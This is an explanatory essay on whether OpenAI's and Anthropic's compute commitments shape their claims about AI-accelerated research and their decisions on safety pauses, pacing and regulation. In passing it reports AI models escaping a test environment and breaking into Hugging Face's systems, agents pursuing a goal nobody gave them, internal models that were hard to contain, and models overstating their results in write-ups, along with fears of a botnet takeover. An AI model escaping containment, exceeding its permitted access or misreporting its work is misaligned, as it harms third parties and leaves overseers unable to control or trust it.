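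### How OpenAI counts the work of its agents

OpenAI calculated its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday by comparing the total time coding agents ran across its research organisation in mid-August 2026 with the hours people worked. Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this equals 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, and that agents running at the same time all add to the total. An agent that spends six hours failing to fix a bug therefore adds far more to the total than one that fixes it in ten minutes. The figure is good evidence only of how quickly researchers adopted agents, which until June had run for fewer hours than people worked.

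Success rates come closer to measuring research. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out uncertain outcomes.

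Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents. *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and checks made up 10% of it, agents would succeed 30% of the time. If researchers then learned to delegate more checks, raising their share to 40%, the success rate would be 47%. OpenAI acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed, but the mix would have to change this much to explain almost the whole rise, and the rate for longer tasks rose even faster.

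In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous Grendel1209 (2026) pointed out a less impressive figure in the November report. OpenAI's researchers were using about ten times as much agent output as in July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. Grendel1209 argued that if AI were really doubling the pace of research, OpenAI should be running many more experiments. That would be true if people's time were the main constraint, but a lab that is short of chips can't run more experiments however many agents it has. Agents might still help it choose better ones. So the slow growth could mean that the agents aren't very useful, or that OpenAI needs the compute it has contracted to buy.

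### Anthropic's 26% and METR's inspection

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of several statistics that labs could publish regularly. "Leading" a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by the time people spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

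Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic's research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check its work.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, tried to measure the gain in speed directly. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October, interviewed employees about fifteen times and studied internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding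 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model.

METR took no payment for this work, but Anthropic could remove anything confidential from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, particularly on the 80% figure.

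Still, METR's result supports the technical-progress explanation for what Anthropic said in autumn 2026. That explanation fits the earlier forecasts less well. When Amodei forecast in January that AI might soon build its successor, Claude was leading almost none of Anthropic's research, by the company's own index. OpenAI set its March 2028 target five months before the month when its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. The forecasters could have extrapolated from other trends, such as the length of software tasks Anthropic's best models could complete, which the company reports rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later. But extrapolating left them more room to believe what suited them than a measured result would have.

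### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist proposed that Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025 because the company was catching up with a method OpenAI had adopted first. OpenAI's progress on the same kind of index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's later speedup was of similar size. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because agents in 2024 were too weak, so nostalgebraist asks why they should get the credit for Anthropic's. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this explanation some support, since it found acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

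METR partly agrees. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it believes AI is the main reason progress has stayed fast since then. Anthropic redacted the evidence for that second belief.

Karthik Tadepalli's objection concerns compute and is more relevant to capital commitments. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, but labs also use chips for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI effectively quadruples the number of researchers and the lab also quadruples their chips, progress is four times as fast. With the extra labour alone, it would be only 2.1 times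 as fast. Allowing for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

If he is right, some of the evidence for automated AI research reflects what a lab can do with more chips, and executives who read it as evidence of automation are giving the AI too much credit.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, draws a much more dramatic conclusion from it. She notes that a model's abilities depend on both training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If each used to provide half the growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need chips to test ideas. If labour and experimental compute are equally important, tripling the rate of discovery with the same chips takes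 nine times as much labour. Under a range of assumptions, she gets four to nine times, then raises this to about ten because the easiest improvements have already been found.

Her calculation helps reconcile estimates that look incompatible. One comes from *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026.

| Estimated speed-up | Who estimated it | What had sped up |
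|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | *My picture of the present in AI*, early 2026 | Research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 4 times | Median of 130 Anthropic research staff, March 2026 | Each person's output, compared with having no AI |
| About 12 times | Anthropic staff, informally, by November 2026 | The work that researchers get done |
| 1.9 times | METR, November 2026 | Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores |

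Researchers could work ten times as fast while models improve only twice as fast. But the agreement between Cotra's figure of ten and the staff's figure of twelve is weaker support than it seems, because hers assumes research compute grew no faster than before. If Tadepalli is right about the chips, Anthropic didn't need a tenfold gain in labour to get the same result.

Cotra also warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's assessment doesn't establish that it compounds, since a single doubling is possible even with the ratio R below 1.

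### Tests by outside researchers

Three outside tests in 2026 gave agents research problems directly, and the results depended on how much of the problem people had already defined. In October, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, and they already knew of it, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

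In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, but the finding matches comments by OpenAI's researchers, who, according to The Rundown AI, criticised agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop" in interviews.

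The third test was much more favourable. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended research tasks, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. They compared Opus 5.5 on each task with the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently. The best models' efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

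These findings are compatible because choosing the next experiment when the goal is fixed is a different skill from thinking of a new method, and models seem to be much better at the first. The TasteVal result also undermines the common view that human "research taste" will hold automation back for long. Anthropic saw earlier hints of this when it showed models 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. In April 2026 its best model suggested a better next step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model the previous November. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers did badly, so this doesn't mean that Claude usually has better judgement than they do.

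Outsiders therefore broadly support the claim that AI can now do a lot of well-defined research. They don't yet support the stronger claim that it can run a research programme, but OpenAI and Anthropic haven't made that claim. If doublings take three months, a test of models from July may be badly out of date by December.

### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. That seems awkward for a company with about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders usually assumed.

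By a rough calculation, such a training run would take up very little of Anthropic's spending. Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second and might manage 40% of that during training. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $140 million, or 0.2% of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic must pay in the year after September 2026. Even at ten times that cost, the final training runs couldn't be the main reason for the contracts.

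Most of the capacity must be for customers and experiments. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which makes sense if researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments. In that case, some of what he counts as algorithmic progress came from Anthropic's spending on compute.

Better algorithms may also need more chips to give their full benefit. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. A lab whose training runs stayed at 10^20 operations would miss most of the benefit. This weakens the case for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, though Davidson thinks the effect is small if labs measure their algorithmic progress every few months,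 as he guesses they do.

Kaplan's statement counts slightly against the pressure account. An executive trying mainly to justify enormous compute contracts would have reason to say that bigger training runs were driving progress. Kaplan said the opposite two weeks after Anthropic's prospectus became final. But an investor could take his statement as good news, since a company that gets more from each chip should find it easier to pay for its chips.

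### Emails and testimony from the Musk lawsuit

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many private emails and notes public. Some are relevant to Pachocki's recollection that OpenAI decided around 2017 that it needed far more compute. In a 2017 email, Ilya Sutskever wrote that nearly all progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that a competitive lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. In December 2018, Musk told OpenAI's leaders that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that they needed billions a year.

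OpenAI had no large compute contracts at the time, so these emails are good evidence for selection. The founders believed in compute before they bought it on a large scale. But believing that bigger experiments work better isn't the same as expecting AI to build its own successor. Of the founders' early emails, Sutskever's 2016 message about a hard takeoff comes closest to expressing that expectation.

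The lawsuit also produced evidence that OpenAI's leaders worried that their statements didn't match their intentions. In 2017 Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, wrote in his diary that it would be a lie to say they were committed to a non-profit if they switched to a for-profit structure three months later. He also asked himself what would get him to a billion dollars. OpenAI says Musk's lawyers quoted the diary out of context. In October 2025 Sutskever testified about a 52-page memo he had written for OpenAI's independent directors in 2023, in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying. The accusation was about how Altman dealt with colleagues, and much of Sutskever's material came from one other executive, Mira Murati.

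These documents give some reason to doubt OpenAI's candour about its structure and management, but none shows an executive privately doubting a technical forecast he was making in public. We would expect to find such doubts if the forecasts were mainly advertising. Most of the documents also predate the contracts of 2025 and 2026, so they can't show whether those contracts changed anyone's mind.

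An email from another case is better evidence for competition. In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft was behind Google in training AI models. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI the next month. The email was internal, so Scott had no outside audience to impress, and it became public only in 2024, through the US government's antitrust case against Google.

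### Anthropic's public and private risk reports

Anthropic gave METR the private version of its August 2026 risk report, which allows a rare direct comparison with the public version. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it also considered an overall speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

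Anthropic's public claim was slightly more modest. The company was preparing to sell shares at the time, and if it had been exaggerating its progress to raise money, we would expect its public claim to be the stronger one.

But Anthropic also had an incentive to claim a smaller speed-up. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which Cotra says the July 2026 version sets at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. Claiming a twofold speed-up would therefore have raised the question of whether Anthropic had crossed its own safety threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Financial pressure and safety rules can evidently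 push a lab's claims in opposite directions, and the safety rules may have had more influence in this case.

### Lab staff and outside researchers

Researchers at the labs seem to expect more from automated AI research than academics do. In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the lab researchers were. The lab researchers were talking to academics about a danger, so they had less reason to promote the idea than an executive on an earnings call does.

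Outside researchers aren't uniformly sceptical either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents assessed the argument that once AI does nearly all research, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A majority thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. Most respondents had no compute contracts to justify, but they were judging what would follow if AI automated research, not when that would happen.

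Selection could explain the remaining gap between lab staff and academics, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join a lab than people who doubt it. Lab staff also see unreleased models that academics don't. Of the 25 people Field and his colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced research abilities for their own use, which would widen that difference in information. Lab employees who own shares also gain if investors believe in automated research.

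METR's inspection comes close to separating these explanations, because it gave insiders' information to people who didn't hold shares in Anthropic. They largely agreed with Anthropic, which suggests that information explains part of the gap. But METR's staff had chosen to study the risks of advanced AI, so they were not typical sceptics. In May 2026 METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated. One member of the team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic. Giving the same access to a group of sceptical academics would have been a better test.

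Sincere insiders can still be wrong about how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment in early 2025, 16 experienced software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. METR made a similar objection to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and also criticised the survey's small sample and wording. Anthropic itself expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than the fourfold increase its researchers reported in March.

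OpenAI's staff sounded both impressed and critical. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, though the question was hypothetical and they may have overstated what they would give up. In interviews, researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last. These views are fairly close to OpenAI's official position, but OpenAI chose which comments to publish.

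Employees' own investments are harder to fake. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares, although the company had authorised sales of more than $10 billion. Many evidently expected the price to keep rising. Belief in the company's claims could explain that expectation, but so could ChatGPT's strong sales.

### What staff fear

In late 2026, private and public views differed most strikingly on danger. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

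These employees would probably lose money if their company couldn't release its best models, so their fears are hard to explain as motivated belief or salesmanship. Someone could still leak a frightening story to make the technology look powerful. But more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the July open letter calling for tools to pace automated AI development, which suggests that the worry is widespread. Axios didn't establish what proportion of staff shared the fears, and frightened people are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

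Staff could also fear a model without believing in recursive self-improvement. A model that is very good at hacking could be too dangerous to release even if it contributed nothing to AI research. The report is therefore stronger evidence that staff believe their models are powerful than that they expect AI to build its own successors.

Executives had expressed related fears in public, including Pachocki in his September essay and Amodei in his estimate that AI might destroy humanity. But Anthropic gave investors a milder account, telling them that its models might become harder to control, while some of its employees thought this had already happened. The employees who spoke to Axios thought the technology was stronger and less safe than advertised. If executives were mainly inflating their claims to pay for compute, we would expect employees to think it was weaker.

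## Have commitments changed decisions about research, release and pace?

Staff and executives at a lab can fear what they are building while the company continues the work because it needs the money. Decisions that require a company to give something up are therefore better evidence of financial pressure than anything its people say.

### Chips for research and chips for customers

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how it divides its compute between research and customers. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and about $2 billion on running models for users. Most of the $5 billion probably went to experiments and unreleased models. By that estimate, OpenAI was putting about 70% of its compute spending into research and training before it signed its largest contracts.

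Later information is vaguer. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that senior researchers were leaving OpenAI because it favoured ChatGPT over long-term research. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that the company still devoted most of its compute and investment to foundational research. If he was right, the 2025 contracts hadn't turned OpenAI into a company that mainly serves customers. However, outsiders can't check what he counted as foundational research.

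Commercial pressure has sometimes led OpenAI to put serving customers ahead of other work. In March 2025, the company moved chips from research to meet heavy demand for its new image generator. Greg Brockman later described this as sacrificing the future for the present. In December 2025, after Google released a strong new model, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Competition explains that decision better than debt does, because Altman also postponed work on advertising, which would have brought in revenue.

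Monthly bills push labs towards products that people will pay for now. OpenAI has nonetheless organised its research around an automated researcher, which it doesn't expect to have until 2028. That decision could still be risk-shifting, or a way to keep investors interested. But research and revenue can also support each other. OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding agents that their own researchers also use. A better agent increases sales and speeds up research, so a lab with no debts would have the same reason to build one.

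Running agents doesn't yet take much of OpenAI's compute. Kahn reports that in mid-August 2026 the median researcher there used more than $600 of compute a day to run agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If 2,000 researchers averaged $2,500 a day for 250 working days, the cost would be $1.25 billion a year, less than 4% of OpenAI's expected revenue in 2026. The experiments that agents help to run could cost far more, but OpenAI would run many of those anyway.

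### Weaker promises to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities got ahead of the company's safety measures, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. It now promises to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, and to delay development only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. According to *What's Happening Now*, the new policy commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts, but leaves it much less constrained. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that stopping training while competitors pushed ahead wouldn't help anyone, and denied that the company was giving in to commercial pressure.

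Anthropic had just raised $30 billion and had agreed to spend tens of billions on compute when it made its safety rules depend on what rivals do, so financial pressure could explain the change. But at least one other lab also made its safety rules depend on rivals.

| Company | Date | New condition | Finances at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | It may lower its safeguards if a rival reaches the same dangerous abilities without them | Small commitments by later standards |
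| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Whether it adopts its own protections may depend on whether other labs adopt similar ones | Alphabet could pay from profits |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Largest contracts still to come |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | It will delay only if it leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | Tens of billions of dollars in contracts |

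Google DeepMind is the most informative case because it had no trouble paying for chips, yet it made its protections conditional a year before Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. Fear of rivals, or a belief that one lab's caution achieves little, was evidently enough to bring about that change. Debt may still have affected how far each company went, since Anthropic abandoned a firmer promise than Google DeepMind had made.

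OpenAI had pledged to pause development of any model that reached its "critical" level of risk until it had better controls. In July 2026 it disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several outside experts thought this might have crossed the critical threshold, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI didn't confirm that, but it paused some training and shut down the unreleased model involved.

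A few weeks later OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated as a critical cybersecurity risk. The rollout didn't necessarily breach the pledge, which allows development to continue once the controls are good enough, and OpenAI had tightened its internal security. But OpenAI decides for itself whether its controls are good enough, and it needs the revenue from new models.

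### The July letter and the September call

On 28 July 2026 AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by 1,171 people, including company leaders such as Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, but didn't mention investors or debts.

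The letter required very little of the companies. Nolan points out that the signatories didn't ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told her that they wanted to be able to pause later rather than to pause now. OpenAI endorsed the effort and placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", in a company statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

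In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that in the Hugging Face attack, a large group of agents had pursued a goal that nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

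His plan had three steps. Anthropic committed by itself to only one of them, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The other two were limits on the pace of progress, agreed jointly by companies in democratic countries, and then an agreement between governments worldwide. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction. On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

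METR was inspecting Anthropic when Amodei made his appeal. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) contrasted the appeal with METR's finding that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. The contrast is a little unfair, because most of the progress METR measured came before September. Still, by METR's finding, Anthropic would have to slow down by about half just to return to its earlier pace.

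Anthropic told investors in October that it would do little more on its own to pace AI development. As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, the company will host evaluators but will accept other forms of pacing only if they apply across the industry. He also thought Anthropic was understating its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Fear of rivals would explain this position, but so would a wish to assure prospective shareholders that Anthropic wouldn't give up revenue while OpenAI kept growing.

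### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic then slowed down somewhat on its own. On 30 November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists other changes. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to safety and security work. After training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making later models more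 capable.

These are the strongest evidence against the idea that commitments force a lab to race. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are usually within a few months of one another. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up half its lead.

However, a short delay doesn't waste much of the compute that Anthropic has contracted to buy. A final training run uses a tiny share of the company's capacity, and Anthropic can use the chips for customers or other experiments in the meantime. It will lose some sales later because its next model will be delayed. Pausing releases costs money sooner, but even that may be bearable for a while. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter even though the US government took the company's two strongest models off the market for several weeks in the summer.

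The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. If a lab trained a better model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would leave its capability researchers without the newest model 16% of the time, while a 90-day wait would mean they always used the previous one.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That rise was worth nearly $100 billion. Other news could have moved the price, and some buyers may have taken the delay as a sign that the unreleased models were extraordinary. But executives who expected shareholders to punish caution would have found no evidence of it here. The rise also makes the delay look like less of a sacrifice.

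The timing has more than one possible explanation. Anthropic insisted on industry-wide action while it was selling shares and acted alone once it had the money, as we would expect if the need for money had been holding it back. But it may have decided on the delay before the sale, since pretraining was due to start in November. It also had a technical reason for the delay. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic based that judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

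### "Regulatory capture" and the replies

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) combines the announcement with an outline for legislation. The legislation would require companies to assess risks, allow outside testing, host evaluators and wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. It would also let the government block training or releases. Amodei still opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

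OpenAI's Altman and Brockman published a proposal the same day for shared limits on how far AI's intelligence could exceed people's. Labs would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. He said the requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but wouldn't work for the many small, specialised models that other companies build. For example, a compliance bill of $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100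 million.

Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Amodei aimed his proposal at frontier companies, so how much it would burden start-ups depends on which companies Congress chose to cover.

Sacks's charge fits the plan's audits and resident evaluators much better than its compulsory wait. The first two impose fixed costs, which hurt small companies most. The wait mainly hurts whoever has the strongest model, because rivals can catch up in the meantime. A leading lab that wanted only protection from competitors would ask for the audits and leave out the wait. Amodei asked for both, though he may expect Congress to pass only the easier parts.

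Commitments can also influence a lab without making it race, by giving it a reason to seek regulatory capture. A company that owes $900 billion needs years of high revenue, so it gains more than most from rules that keep cheaper competitors out. But Amodei was already asking the US Senate for AI regulation in July 2023, when Anthropic had no large compute contracts. The contracts therefore didn't create Anthropic's support for regulation, though they may have made regulation more valuable to the company.

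In September, Sacks had made the simpler objection that labs don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Anthropic's delay later showed that he was right about a lab acting alone. But competing labs that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei had acknowledged in his first essay that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and needed government support.

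Other critics want regulation but don't trust the labs to design it, an objection that holds even if Amodei is sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares, while promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) also wants the government to act, but without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

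### What protects a decision to slow down

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh its public purpose against profit. Under Delaware law, holders of $2 million of a listed company's shares can sue over how directors balance the two, but a court will usually accept any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. Anthropic's directors could therefore defend a costly delay in court, but the law doesn't require them to delay. A company can also give up its public benefit status, as xAI did in 2024.

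An investor who wanted faster releases couldn't replace Anthropic's management by buying shares, because the co-founders keep 50.1% of the vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints most of the board, according to press reports quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). But Mowshowitz says that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it will run the company only after enough founders have left. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

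For now, most of the protection depends on what the founders want. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and has used his freedom from shareholders to spend more on AI, not to slow down. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal interest in the share price, although a higher price would give them more to donate.

OpenAI's formal protection is stronger in one respect. When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. A committee of its non-profit parent can stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra under these rules, so the committee either was satisfied with the safeguards or chose not to use its power.

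None of these arrangements protects a lab from its suppliers, so any financial pressure on decisions about pace is more likely to come from contracts and the need for new capital than from shareholders' votes.

### What the labs would do if their rivals stopped

We could separate the effect of debt from the fear of rivals if every other lab verifiably stopped. A lab that had been racing only because of its rivals would stop too, while one that had been racing to pay its suppliers would continue because it would still owe them money.

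The labs mostly claim to be in the first group. Anthropic has said it would expect to join a verified slowdown or pause. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would favour a pause if every company and country took part. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until labs agree on shared safety standards, and he thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". These statements commit the labs to little, because few people expect their rivals to stop. In June a sceptic quoted by Scientific American thought Musk would never slow down, but three months later Musk supported Amodei's appeal.

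Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how long it could afford to keep its word and pause. If a pause held revenue at $68 billion a year, and costs other than compute stayed at their third-quarter rate of about $23 billion a year, excluding a one-off charge for donations, Anthropic would have $45 billion a year for suppliers. It has to pay them $70.7 billion in the first year and an average of about $117 billion a year from then through 2030. Its $131.9 billion of cash would cover the shortfall until early 2029. Money from its public offering would extend that period, as would using its right to leave the SpaceX contract.

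Debt therefore gives Anthropic little reason to refuse a pause of a year or two, especially as its sales would probably keep growing while businesses found more uses for existing models. Debt would be a stronger reason to refuse a pause of five years. Fear of rivals explains Anthropic's reluctance to stop alone much better than debt does.

OpenAI has less room to pause. It expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in over five years, even with revenue rising almost tenfold by 2030. A pause that stopped its growth would make that gap much larger and give investors less reason to fill it. Google DeepMind could pause longest, because Alphabet's advertising revenue doesn't depend on having a better model next year.

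A pause required by law wouldn't necessarily cancel the bills either. Anthropic can leave its three large cloud contracts only if the supplier breaches them. Investors outside the labs would lose money too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. So even if the law also stopped all of its rivals, a heavily indebted lab would have a reason to lobby against a long pause, and it would have many allies.
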